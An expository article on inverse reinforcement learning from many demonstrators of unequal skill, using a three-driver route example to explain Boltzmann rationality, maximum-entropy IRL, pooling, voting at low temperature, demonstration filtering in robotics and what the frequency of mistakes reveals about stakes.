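# Learning what people value from many demonstrators of unequal skill

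## Learning what people value from what they do

Phones and navigation apps record the routes that millions of people drive. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what people value from behavioural records like these. Classic IRL learns from an expert, someone who does the task about as well as anyone can. Most people in the records are not experts, and researchers disagree about whether to filter them out, average them in, or treat the gap between good and poor performance as information.

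Three people drive from the same station to the same hospital. The main road takes 25 minutes, and a shortcut through side streets takes 20. A cab driver knows the shortcut and almost always uses it. A commuter knows it too but often misses the turn. A visitor is new to the city and guesses. Each driver's phone records a trace of the route, with times along it. What could someone infer from the traces alone about which route is good?

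From the cab driver's trace, that the shortcut is probably better, though neither why nor by how much. The commuter's trips lean the same way, but anyone who looked at a single day might catch a missed turn and conclude the opposite. The visitor's trace seems worthless. (It has one use, as it happens: it shows how long the main road takes, which the cab driver's phone may never record.)

### Some terms

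A *demonstrator* is a person or program whose recorded behaviour is used for learning. A *reward function* gives each action in each situation a numerical score that represents what the demonstrator values. If the three drivers care only about time, every minute on the road scores −1, so the 20-minute shortcut scores −20 and the 25-minute main road scores −25. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a policy for a single junction might be to take the shortcut 62% of the time.

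*Skill* means how well a person's actions serve that person's own reward function; papers often say "expertise". The word "own" matters here. Someone who takes a slow road along the river for the view is not driving badly. *Suboptimality* is the reward a demonstrator loses compared with the best possible policy. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, write it as

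SubOpt(r, d) = max over d′ of (r · d′) − r · d

where d lists how often the demonstrator takes each action in each situation, and d′ runs over every such list that some policy could produce. A commuter who misses the turn on 38% of trips, at a cost of five minutes each time, has a suboptimality of 1.9 minutes per trip. The r in the formula is easy to overlook. Nobody can compute a suboptimality without first saying what the reward is, and the reward is the thing IRL sets out to find.

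### Why even a perfect expert leaves the reward open

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They had two uses in mind: learning skilled behaviour from a demonstrator, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. The first use overlaps with *imitation learning*, learning to act as demonstrators do, with or without inferring a reward function.

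Even an endless supply of traces from a perfect cab driver would not be enough to determine the reward. If every action scores zero, all routes tie, and whatever the driver does is optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lists this constant reward as one of three sources of ambiguity. The second is the choice of units. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment, so scores of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same preferences. Amin and Singh regard both of these as superficial. The third is more serious, because two reward functions can express different preferences and still make the same behaviour optimal. If the driver's shortcut is quicker, has fewer traffic lights and runs past a park, then a preference for speed, for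 fewer lights or for trees would explain the choice equally well. The *feasible reward set* contains all the reward functions consistent with the observed behaviour and with the assumptions made about it.

Adding a constant to every reward does not change the best policy for Amin and Singh's agent, which collects reward forever, but it can for a driver, whose trip ends. If every road segment scores +1, the best policy is never to arrive, and if every segment scores −1, the best route is the one with the fewest segments. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route-choice research, therefore call constant shifts harmless only where the length of the trip is fixed or otherwise controlled. The all-zero reward fits every route whether or not trip length is controlled.

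Amin and Singh's remedy for the serious kind of ambiguity is to watch the same agent in several environments. If the park were somewhere else, a driver who loves trees and one who loves speed would take different routes. Amin and Singh prove that a few experiments are enough if the experimenter can rearrange the environment at will. Nobody can rearrange a city that way, so phone records come from the street network as it stands, apart from occasional closures or new tolls.

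### Models that allow for mistakes

The assumption of perfect behaviour also breaks as soon as the commuter comes in. A perfect driver uses two routes only if they are exactly as good as each other, so a method that took the commuter for perfect would have to conclude that the shortcut is worth nothing. The usual repair is *Boltzmann rationality*, a model in which better actions are exponentially more likely but mistakes still occur:

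P(a) ∝ exp(β · r(a))

To turn this into a probability, divide exp(β · r(a)) by the sum of the same expression over all available actions. In a trip with many junctions, r(a) gives way to the total reward that the driver can expect from that action onwards. The *rationality parameter* β measures how reliably a person picks the better action. At zero the choice is random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, point out that psychologists and economists use the same model widely. With a reward of −1 per minute and some invented values of β, the three drivers look like this:

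| Driver | β | Chance of taking the shortcut | Average time lost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cab driver | 1 | 99.3% | 2 seconds |
| Commuter | 0.1 | 62% | 1.9 minutes |
| Visitor | 0 | 50% | 2.5 minutes |

Only the product of β and r enters the formula, so a commuter who cares half as much about each minute but chooses twice as reliably would produce the same pattern of choices. Tran and colleagues point out more generally that a rescaled reward is indistinguishable from the original if the noise is rescaled to match. We therefore cannot tell carelessness from indifference using one person's record at one junction without a further assumption.

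*Maximum-entropy IRL* applies the exponential idea to whole routes, and it has become the standard method. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed it to model the route preferences of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They describe each route by its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and take the reward to be a weighted sum of them, θ · f. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the average features of the observed trips. The method picks the one with maximum entropy, that is, the one that commits itself to no preference beyond what matching those averages requires. It has the form

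P(route) = exp(θ · f(route)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Fitting is a loop. Start with some weights, compute the average features the model would produce, subtract them from the observed averages, and shift the weights in the direction of the difference until it vanishes.

With one feature and two routes, the loop can be done by hand. Suppose the commuter's trips average 21.9 minutes. To match that average, the model must put 62% of trips on the 20-minute route and 38% on the 25-minute one, which requires a weight of about −0.1 per minute. This weight is the commuter's β of 0.1 multiplied by the reward of −1 per minute. The method recovers only this product, not β or the reward separately.

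Modelling whole routes differs from applying the Boltzmann formula at each junction. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch and fork later. A driver who chooses at random at each fork takes the separate route half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. The maximum-entropy model assigns all three equal probability. The two models would infer different rewards from the same traces because one treats each turn as a random choice and the other treats the whole route as one.

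### The case for using everybody

Non-experts are useful to learn from partly because there are many of them, and random slips tend to cancel over many trips. They also go where experts never do. The cab driver does not enter the dead end behind the station, so the cab driver's traces contain nothing about how to get out of it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, uses city driving to show how a robot trained by *imitation* of an expert's turns can fail at intersections the expert never visited. Commuters and visitors, as a group, have been to most of those intersections, sometimes by accident.

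An expert who always takes the faster road behaves the same way whether it saves one minute or twenty. A fallible driver probably makes the twenty-minute mistake less often than the one-minute mistake, and if so, the pattern of mistakes helps show how much is at stake. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this idea in three simulated environments and found that some kinds and amounts of irrationality led to better inference of the reward than perfect rationality did. They also proved that in some cases rational behaviour contains no information about the reward, while certain irrational behaviour contains as much as theoretically possible. Their result depends on modelling the irrationality correctly, which is hard to do for real people.

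Weaker demonstrators can also help show what people value without any model of how their mistakes come about. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) considers an optimal demonstrator alongside several weaker ones, such as racing drivers from amateur to professional, and shows that the weaker ones can significantly shrink the feasible reward set (the rewards consistent with the observed behaviour). Kim and colleagues drop the optimal demonstrator. They prove that a crowd in which nobody comes near the best policy can still be used to identify, to within a stated error, which rewards make that policy optimal. This requires the crowd to cover a wide enough range of behaviour and someone to supply a valid and fairly tight upper limit on each person's suboptimality.

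The strongest form of the proposal is that a large, varied group of mediocre performers could reveal what people value more fully than a few experts would. The mathematics holds under its assumptions, but it is much less clear whether phone data meet them.

### Three reasons why two people act differently

So far, this section has assumed that the cab driver and the commuter want the same thing and differ only in how well they get it. People may also take different roads because they have different information. The visitor may be a careful, quick-witted driver who does not know that the shortcut exists. The table above gives the visitor a β of zero, as if they were choosing at random, but a good map would fix their lack of information. *Empirical Study of Effect of Dynamic Travel Time Information* (2020) is consistent with this. In that small route-choice experiment, real-time travel information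 made drivers' choices more rational, especially when they lacked long experience of the routes.

Demonstrators can also have different goals. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers* (2019) reports a web survey in which drivers named speed as the factor they considered most. But when asked to pick a route home from work on a mock navigation screen, 49.1% chose the fuel-efficient route and only 18.4% chose the fastest. Anyone who scored these people by travel time would rate about half of them as poor drivers, when they may have been good at saving fuel.

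Tran and colleagues offer six explanations for why a driver might appear to avoid a toll road: the driver minds the price, has to drop a child at school by a deadline, has no access to a vehicle, does not know the roads well enough, is responding to congestion, or did take the toll road but the GPS lost the signal. A flexible enough reward function can fit all six, but it would then represent a school deadline or a lost GPS signal as something the driver values.

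Most work on mixed crowds handles this with the *shared-reward assumption*, which holds that demonstrators want the same thing and differ only in skill. Beliaev and Pedarsani's model is typical. It has one true reward r, and each person i acts on a distorted copy r + ε_i, with a personal β_i for how precisely they choose. The term ε_i represents error in perceiving the true reward. But a person who makes no such error and simply has different tastes would produce the same equation, and we cannot tell from the traces which is the case. The assumption seems safe for racing drivers, who all want a shorter lap, but much less safe for people crossing a city.

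### Good behaviour and the reward behind it

Someone who collects driving records may want to build a system that drives well or may want to know what drivers value. One can build such a system without learning what drivers value. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, "even though we may never recover the expert's reward function".

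If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is w · μ, where w holds the weights and μ the average feature totals that the policy produces. If a learner's totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, the difference in value, w · (μ_learner − μ_expert), cannot exceed ε for any weights of length at most one. So if the learner's trips match the cab driver's in minutes, traffic lights and trees, they are as good as the driver's, whichever of those the driver cares about.

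However, the guarantee is only that the system will do as well as the demonstrator, which is a poor result when the demonstrators are a crowd of mixed skill. A system that matches the commuter's features will miss the turn as often as the commuter does. To do better than the people it learns from, a system needs some idea of what they were trying to do, so the reward matters more with non-experts than with experts.

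A method can outperform the demonstrator without having found the right reward. Suppose a method wrongly infers from the commuter's trips that the commuter likes trees. A planner with that reward takes the shortcut past the park every time and beats the commuter by nearly two minutes a trip, so the method passes any test run on those streets. Then roadworks add ten minutes to the shortcut, and the planner keeps sending cars down it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* that rewards that explain the same behaviour equally well may lead to different policies in a new setting. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that imitation can be enough where the demonstrations took place, but that the reward is needed when the environment changes.

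The two questions also require different evidence. Tran and colleagues argue that predicting held-out trips tests prediction for the same population on the same network. To find out whether a method has recovered a reward, a researcher needs either a real intervention, such as a closure or a toll, or data from simulated demonstrators whose reward is known. Phone records contain huge numbers of held-out trips but only occasional interventions, so the evidence that is easiest to collect mostly tests prediction.

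## Treating a mixed crowd as one expert

The simplest way to learn from a crowd is to treat it as a single expert. In the driving example, this means pooling the trips of the cab driver, the commuter and the visitor without recording who made each one, then running maximum-entropy IRL on them all. If the three drivers contribute equally many trips, 71% of the pooled trips use the shortcut and the average trip lasts 21.5 minutes. The fitted model reproduces that average, so it also takes the shortcut 71% of the time, which is more often than the commuter (62%) and the visitor (50%) but much less often than the cab driver (99%).

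### Why pooling produces an average driver

Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that this always happens when a method matches features. As before, the value of a policy is the reward weights times the policy's average feature totals, written here as θ* · f̄. Matching features gives the learned policy the same totals as the pooled data. If N demonstrators supply equally many trips, the pooled totals are the average of the individual ones, apart from sampling noise, which fades as trips accumulate. So

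θ* · f̄_learned = θ* · (f̄_1 + … + f̄_N) / N = (θ* · f̄_1 + … + θ* · f̄_N) / N

and the right-hand side is the average reward of the demonstrators. The equation holds for any θ*. Whatever the drivers care about, the learned policy gets exactly as much of it as they do on average, and it can equal the best of them only if they are all equally good.

Phone records violate the assumption of equal contributions, since some people log hundreds of trips and others a handful. The same algebra then gives a policy as good as the average *trip*, whose quality depends mostly on the heaviest users.

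The bound applies to the policy, which reproduces the crowd's mix of choices. The reward behind that policy can be more useful. To put 71% of trips on the shortcut, the fitted weight must be about −0.17 per minute. The average of the three drivers' β values is 0.37, so averaging people's choices is not the same as averaging their reliability. The fitted weight is too small in magnitude for the cab driver, but it has the right sign. In this example, a planner that always takes the route with the highest fitted reward would drive perfectly, using the shortcut every time.

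Pooling works here because none of the three drivers prefers the slow road. In one of Beliaev and Pedarsani's simulations, flawed demonstrators crossed a grid on which a trip could end in any of three corners. Their errors took them to the top-left corner more often than the true reward justified. Pooled IRL therefore assigned that corner too high a reward, and a planner using that reward would overvalue the corner on every trip. Beliaev and Pedarsani's own algorithm, which estimates each demonstrator's errors, removed the bias.

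### How a crowd can beat its members

Whether demonstrators' mistakes cancel out depends on how they are spread across decisions. Suppose five drivers pass the same five junctions, each with one correct turn, and every driver chooses correctly at three of them. The group makes ten mistakes, and the table shows three ways to distribute them.

| Drivers who go wrong at | A | B | C | D | E | Majority is correct at |
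|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered mistakes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 of 5 junctions |
| Overlapping mistakes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 5 junctions |
| Coinciding mistakes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 of 5 junctions |

A policy that copies the crowd's proportions is correct 60% of the time in every row, as the averaging bound requires. A majority vote is always correct in the top row, because the errors are too scattered to form a majority at any junction. In the bottom row, the errors coincide and form a majority at two junctions, so the vote is no more accurate than any one driver. In the middle row, the vote is less accurate than every driver.

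When drivers make mistakes independently, the result gets closer to the top row as the group grows. If each driver has a 40% chance of going wrong at each junction regardless of what the others do, the majority is correct 68% of the time with five drivers, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101. If the drivers all go wrong together, adding more of them doesn't make the majority more accurate.

Turning a pooled policy into a vote only requires changing how it picks actions. Programmers who work with language models do this with a setting called *temperature*, written τ, which raises each option's probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves a 60/40 split as it is. At 0.5 the split becomes 69/31, at 0.1 it becomes 98/2, and near zero the most popular option wins every time. In maximum-entropy IRL, lowering the temperature amounts to multiplying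 all the reward weights by 1/τ, which is the same as raising β.

### Chess players rated below 1000

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this on chess, where skill is easy to measure. They trained three neural networks, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in the written records of human games from Lichess, a free chess site. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and the third from those up to 1500. The networks were given no board, rules or player ratings.

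Each network then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, which the researchers had rated at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 on the same site. A network that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. At a temperature of 1, no network played better than the best players it had learned from. At 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The network capped at 1500 did not outplay the best players it had learned from at any temperature.

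Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. For the network capped at 1000, the lower temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the network's chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, but by more than five percentage points in some positions. The network also found Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time instead of 23%. One would expect these results if weak players mostly play sensible moves and lose through occasional blunders, and different players blunder in different ways.

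Zhang and colleagues also prove that imitation without the lower temperature could not have done this. A network that learns to predict moves from unlimited data ends up giving each move y in position x the average of the probabilities that the k players give it:

f̄(y | x) = (f_1(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)) / k

The expected reward of a policy is linear in these probabilities, so the network's reward is the average of the players' rewards and cannot exceed the best player's. This is the averaging bound again, applied to move probabilities instead of feature totals. The proof assumes every player is equally likely to supply the move in any given position.

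Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner with a low temperature beats its sources for two kinds of data. The first comes from a single person who usually chooses well and otherwise chooses at random. The commuter is such a person, and takes the shortcut on 62% of trips, so a vote among all the commuter's trips picks it every time. The second comes from a group in which each member knows one area perfectly and guesses elsewhere. The guesses spread evenly over the options, so the one person who knows the area decides the vote.

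To explain why the third network failed to improve on its players, the researchers hypothesize that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. The mistakes stronger players still make would then be ones they share. The researchers measured how widely players' moves spread in positions that occur often, and found less spread in the data with higher rating caps. This is only weak support for the hypothesis, much weaker than the evidence that voting works. The measurement leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat, and a wide spread of moves does not establish that the errors are independent. A small network playing without a board might also have trouble getting much beyond 1500 whatever its data.

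### Crowds whose members know different things

With more than two options, the correct one can win with far less than half of the votes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented many facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and were wrong about the rest. They trained a language model on paragraphs the experts wrote. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but was about as accurate as the experts at temperature 1. The researchers drew each expert's errors independently, so the wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives.

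Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which a vote would preserve. They describe another way for a crowd to outperform its members that works even when misconceptions are shared. It requires people to appear in the data more often in situations they know how to handle.

Suppose one driver lives in the north of a city and another in the south. Each turns correctly 90% of the time in their own half and 50% of the time in the other, so each would be correct 70% of the time across the whole city. If both drove equally in each half, the pooled data would also be 70% correct. But if each makes 80% of their trips in their own half, 82% of the recorded turns in either half are correct (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%). A policy that copies the pooled data would then be correct 82% of the time across the city, beating both drivers' 70% without any vote. The averaging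 bound still holds, because the average recorded turn is also 82% correct.

For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that pooling can beat both only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

where r_a(x) is the reward that expert a earns in situation x, g(a | x) is the probability that data about x come from a, and the average runs over the situations in the test. In words, whoever is better at something must also tend to supply more of the data about it. In their simulations, a model trained on enough specialists became almost perfectly accurate even when each specialist knew only 1% of the facts, provided that they wrote mostly about what they knew.

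Drivers probably meet this condition to some extent, since most people drive most often on roads they know. Tourist districts and airport roads are likely exceptions, because visitors may outnumber locals there.

Combining two people's knowledge into something neither knew is harder. When a question required one fact from each of two specialists, the model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. It got more than 60% right when it first wrote out the intermediate fact. The equivalent for drivers would be a route across the city that joins the northerner's shortcuts to the southerner's.

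### Teachers with nearly the same reward

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) models mistakes as errors in the teachers' rewards, rather than the slips or gaps in knowledge considered so far. The teachers share an underlying reward with weights w*, but each teacher i acts optimally for the weights w_i = w* + η_i, where η_i is random noise. The aim is to find a policy that does well under w*.

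Pooling again gives the average. Noothigattu and colleagues compare a feature-matching policy with a *uniform mixture*, which picks one teacher at random for each trip and follows that teacher throughout. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two policies' rewards differ by no more than ε, provided that the match is close enough, each recording is long enough, and the number of teachers n satisfies

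n ≥ 72 · ln(2/δ) · d / (ε² · (1 − γ)²)

Here d is the number of features and γ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With three features, γ = 0.9 and 95% confidence, getting within 1 point on a scale where no policy can score above about 17 takes some 80,000 teachers. A laboratory could not recruit that many, but a navigation app could easily have them. (The formula gives a number that is always sufficient, and fewer may do.)

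How bad is the average teacher? Write μ_i for teacher i's feature totals and μ* for those of the best policy. The teacher prefers their own policy under their own weights, so w_i · μ_i ≥ w_i · μ*. Substituting w* + η_i for w_i and rearranging gives

w* · μ* − w* · μ_i ≤ η_i · (μ_i − μ*)

The left-hand side is the teacher's suboptimality. If the disturbance η_i is small, so is this loss, even when the teacher behaves quite differently from the best policy. Noothigattu and colleagues use similar reasoning to bound the expected loss of the mixture. The bound grows in proportion to the number of features, and adding teachers does not reduce it, because the new teachers are as flawed as the existing ones.

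A vote can also fail badly, even when the disturbances are independent. Suppose there are three roads: a fast one through an industrial estate, a slow one along the river, and one that is fairly fast and fairly pretty. The shared reward weighs speed and scenery equally and slightly favours the third road. But teachers whose weights lean somewhat towards speed take the industrial road, those who lean towards scenery take the river road, and few are balanced enough to take the third, so the best road gets the fewest votes.

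Noothigattu and colleagues simulated a choice of this kind with 500 teachers. Under the shared reward, the compromise scored 2 and each extreme scored 2 − δ, where δ is the gap between the options, not the probability in the formula above. With a noise level of 1, the most popular option was usually wrong when δ was below about 1. Their algorithm recovered the compromise in practically every run, even when δ was so small that hardly any teacher chose it. The algorithm searches for the shared weights that would best reproduce the shares of all three options. If the extremes are equally popular, the shared weights must be balanced, and the compromise scores highest under balanced weights. The method requires a known noise distribution and works only for a single choice. In randomly generated problems of that kind, the most popular option is usually the best one anyway.

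In the worst case, for any algorithm there is a shared reward under which it does no better than the average teacher. The researchers construct an example with four features and two possible shared rewards. Under either reward, exactly a third of the teachers choose each of three options, but the best option differs between the two rewards. Even observing an infinite number of teachers would not reveal which reward is the true one.

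If the shared-reward assumption is false because drivers differ in how much they enjoy a river view, the compromise road suits hardly any of them.

### Keeping only the best

The obvious alternative to pooling is to discard the poor demonstrators. The best measurements of how much this helps come from robotics, where researchers can have people of known ability perform the same task. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) asked six people to steer simulated robot arms remotely. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each gave 50 demonstrations per task. A single proficient operator provided a separate dataset. The data, called robomimic, became a standard benchmark.

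The table gives success rates on one of the tasks, picking up a square nut and fitting it onto a rod. Both networks imitate the operators' movements, but the first uses only the current observation, while the second also uses recent ones.

| Demonstrations used | Number | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inexperienced operators | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Two experienced operators | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
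| Experienced and inexperienced operators | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| All six operators | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| One proficient operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |

The network without memory did better when trained on only the experienced operators' demonstrations than on everybody's. The network with memory did 12 points worse that way, and even the inexperienced operators' demonstrations helped when added to the experienced ones. The full pool was three times as large, however, so this does not show that poor demonstrations are as good as good ones. When the number of demonstrations was the same, the better ones gave better results: 84.0% with 200 from the proficient operator, and 73.3% with 200 from the mixed pair of groups. In practice, the choice is often between a small good dataset and a large mixed one that contains it, and there the better option depended on which network was trained.

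Mandlekar and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning methods on data that marked which attempts had succeeded, which gave the methods some basis for separating good actions from bad. These methods had done well on mixed data produced by machines, but on the six operators' data for the nut task, the two standard methods succeeded 14.0% and 0.7% of the time.

Variety among demonstrators helps in chess but can do harm in robotics. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that differences between operators can confuse a learner, largely because people perform the same movements at different speeds. The contrast with chess may partly arise because chess moves are discrete choices, while physical movements are continuous. If half of the operators reach around an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that minimises squared error learns the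 average path, which hits the obstacle, whereas a vote would select one of the two workable paths. Consistent with this, Mandlekar and colleagues found that performance on the mixed data dropped substantially, by 58% in relative terms on one task, when the network could represent only one movement at a time instead of several alternatives.

Newer networks have changed the comparison somewhat. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, trained *diffusion policies*, which produce a short sequence of movements by gradually removing noise from a random one. On the nut task, training on all 300 demonstrations gave 76% success and training on the experienced operators' 100 gave 78%, so selecting by operator made almost no difference. Selecting individual demonstrations by smoothness, on the grounds that skilled movement is less jerky, made more difference. Training on the smoothest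 50 of the experienced operators' demonstrations gave 82%, and training on the other 50 gave 47%. Apparently good operators also give some bad demonstrations, which selecting by operator doesn't filter out.

The gain was larger on a harder task, in which two arms pass a hammer between them. Training on all 300 demonstrations gave a success rate of 39%, and training on the 50 smoothest gave 55% under the better of two measures of smoothness. On a real robot that pushed a block, the smoothest half of the demonstrations gave 88%, against 68% for the full set and 59% for random halves. Each policy had 25 trials, so the difference between 88% and 68% is five trials, and the exact size of the gain is uncertain. On a second real-robot task, which had fewer and cleaner demonstrations, filtering made no difference.

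Kulkarni and colleagues write the trade-off as an approximate formula for the error that remains after keeping k demonstrations:

error(k) ≈ σ²(k) + C · d / (k · T)

The first term is the disagreement among the remaining demonstrations, which falls as noisy ones are removed. The second is the penalty for having less data, where d is the complexity of the policy, T is the length of a demonstration and C is a constant. Filtering helps until the second term grows faster than the first shrinks. The formula doesn't account for coverage. If only the clumsy operators dropped the nut, removing their demonstrations also removes every example of picking it up again.

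Researchers agree less about how to identify the best demonstrations. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) also reports that filtered data beat mixed data, both on robomimic and on a dataset from lay operators, and that its filter came close to selection by true quality. But Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, found that intuitive measures of quality sometimes do worse than choosing at random. *CUPID* instead trains a policy on all the demonstrations, lets the robot attempt the task, and estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the actions taken in successful and failed attempts. It then keeps the demonstrations that contributed most to success. Less than a third of the robomimic data, chosen this way, was enough to match the best results on the benchmark. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) adds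 that the demonstrations people judge to be good do not necessarily produce the best policy.

These methods are hard to apply to drivers. *CUPID* requires a record of whether each attempt succeeded, and Kulkarni and colleagues assume that someone has already removed the failures. Success is easy to judge when the task is to put a nut on a rod, but nearly every recorded trip ends where the driver was going. A researcher would already need to know what the driver values to judge which of two completed trips was better. Measuring smoothness does not solve this problem, because a driver can take the wrong road and still drive smoothly.

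## What the frequency of mistakes reveals

Selecting only the best demonstrators discards everyone else's mistakes, and the frequency of those mistakes may help show how much is at stake. Boltzmann rationality expresses this idea mathematically.

### From percentages to stakes

Suppose a driver chooses between two roads whose rewards differ by Δ. The chance of taking each road is proportional to exp(β · r), so dividing one chance by the other gives

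P(better) / P(worse) = exp(β · r_better) / exp(β · r_worse) = exp(β · Δ)

The left-hand side is the odds of choosing correctly. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

log-odds = β · Δ

Log-odds of 0 correspond to choosing correctly 50% of the time, 1 to 73%, 2 to 88% and 3 to 95%. Under this model, raising accuracy from 88% to 95% takes as large an increase in the stakes as raising it from 50% to 73%.

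Suppose the cab driver and the commuter both regularly pass a bridge and a market, and at each place one of two roads is better. The table gives the share of trips on which each driver takes the better road, with the log-odds in brackets.

| | Bridge | Market | Bridge ÷ market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cab driver | 95% (2.94) | 81% (1.45) | 2.0 |
| Commuter | 70% (0.85) | 60% (0.41) | 2.1 |
| Cab driver ÷ commuter | 3.5 | 3.6 | |

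Both drivers face the same Δ at any one place, so the ratio of their log-odds there equals the ratio of their β values. The cab driver is about 3.5 times as reliable as the commuter. Each driver's β is the same at both places, so the ratio of one driver's log-odds at the two places equals the ratio of the stakes. Choosing correctly matters about twice as much at the bridge as at the market. We could not learn this from a flawless driver, because the log-odds would be infinite at both places. Even after 100 faultless trips, we could conclude only that the driver's miss rate is probably below 3%, which is compatible with any stakes above a certain size.

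The method extends to more than two roads and to people who are still learning their way around. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of learner. If we know only that a learner's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, we can hope to learn only which action is best. But if the learner's behaviour settles into a Boltzmann policy with a known β, we can recover the reward of every action, up to a constant, by dividing the logarithm of its frequency by β. The guaranteed accuracy gets worse as the rarest action gets rarer, so roads that people almost never take are the hardest to value.

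### A check on the shared-reward assumption

If the cab driver and the commuter want the same thing and differ only in skill, the ratio of their log-odds must be the same everywhere. Ratios of 3.5 and 3.6 are consistent with this. If the commuter had instead taken the faster road at the market on only 45% of trips, the log-odds there would be −0.20 and the ratio about −7. No pair of positive β values can produce both that ratio and the 3.5 at the bridge. Perhaps the commuter likes the slower road past the market stalls. Whatever the reason, a ratio that varies this much between places counts against the assumption that the two share a reward.

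The check gets stricter with more drivers and places. With N drivers and J places, the model must fit N × J log-odds using only N + J − 1 adjustable numbers, which leaves (N − 1)(J − 1) ways for it to fail. There is one way with two drivers at two places, and there are 4,851 with 100 drivers at 50 places.

Each check needs a lot of data, though. If the commuter's 60% comes from 100 trips, the log-odds of 0.41 have a standard error of 0.20, and the ratio is too imprecise to be of much use. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the estimate takes about 2,500 trips, or ten years at one trip per working day.

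A ratio can also break because a person's skill varies by place. The commuter may know the streets around the bridge well and those around the market badly, in which case no single β describes their skill. Even when a ratio holds, two people may not be equally keen to save time, since someone who cares less about everything looks the same as someone less skilled.

### What stays undetermined

Choices depend only on the product of β and reward, so the table gives only ratios of skill and ratios of stakes, not absolute values. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity among competing players. One outside fact can determine the scale. If a map shows that the better road at the bridge saves six minutes, and the drivers care only about time, then the cab driver's β is 0.49 per minute and the better road at the market saves about three minutes.

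The percentages also don't determine the sign of β. Reversing the signs of both β and the reward leaves their product unchanged, so a driver who likes slow roads and reliably picks them produces the same record as one who wants fast roads but reliably picks slow ones. Researchers normally resolve this by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they want. That is reasonable for most people most of the time, but the percentages cannot confirm it. A general impossibility theorem extends the problem to other models of how people choose.

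Finally, we cannot infer from the percentages whether a constant has been added to every reward. *ResponseRank* (2025), which studies learning rewards from people's comparisons of pairs of items, adds that such data allow meaningful comparisons only between items connected by similar comparisons.

### When the less reliable driver is more informative

How unreliable should a driver be, ideally? Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives a formula for the information that a single choice contains about Δ when β is known:

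information = β² · q · (1 − q)

where q is the probability of choosing the better option. The factor q(1 − q) is largest when the driver is wrong half the time and vanishes when the driver is never wrong, while β² pulls in the other direction. One divided by this quantity is roughly the number of trips needed to estimate Δ with a standard error of 1. The next table applies this to the cab driver and the commuter with their original β values, plus a fairly good driver in between. It gives the approximate number of trips needed to estimate, to within about a minute, how much time the better road saves.

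| Driver | β | Road saves 1 minute | Road saves 5 minutes | Road saves 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cab driver | 1 | 5 | 150 | 22,000 |
| Fairly good driver | 0.5 | 17 | 57 | 600 |
| Commuter | 0.1 | 400 | 430 | 510 |

The cab driver is by far the best source on small savings but nearly useless on large ones, because a driver this reliable misses a ten-minute saving only about once in 22,000 trips. For any given saving, the most informative driver chooses correctly about 92% of the time. Some unreliability therefore helps, but the commuter, who chooses correctly 62% of the time at the original shortcut, is much less reliable than would be ideal.

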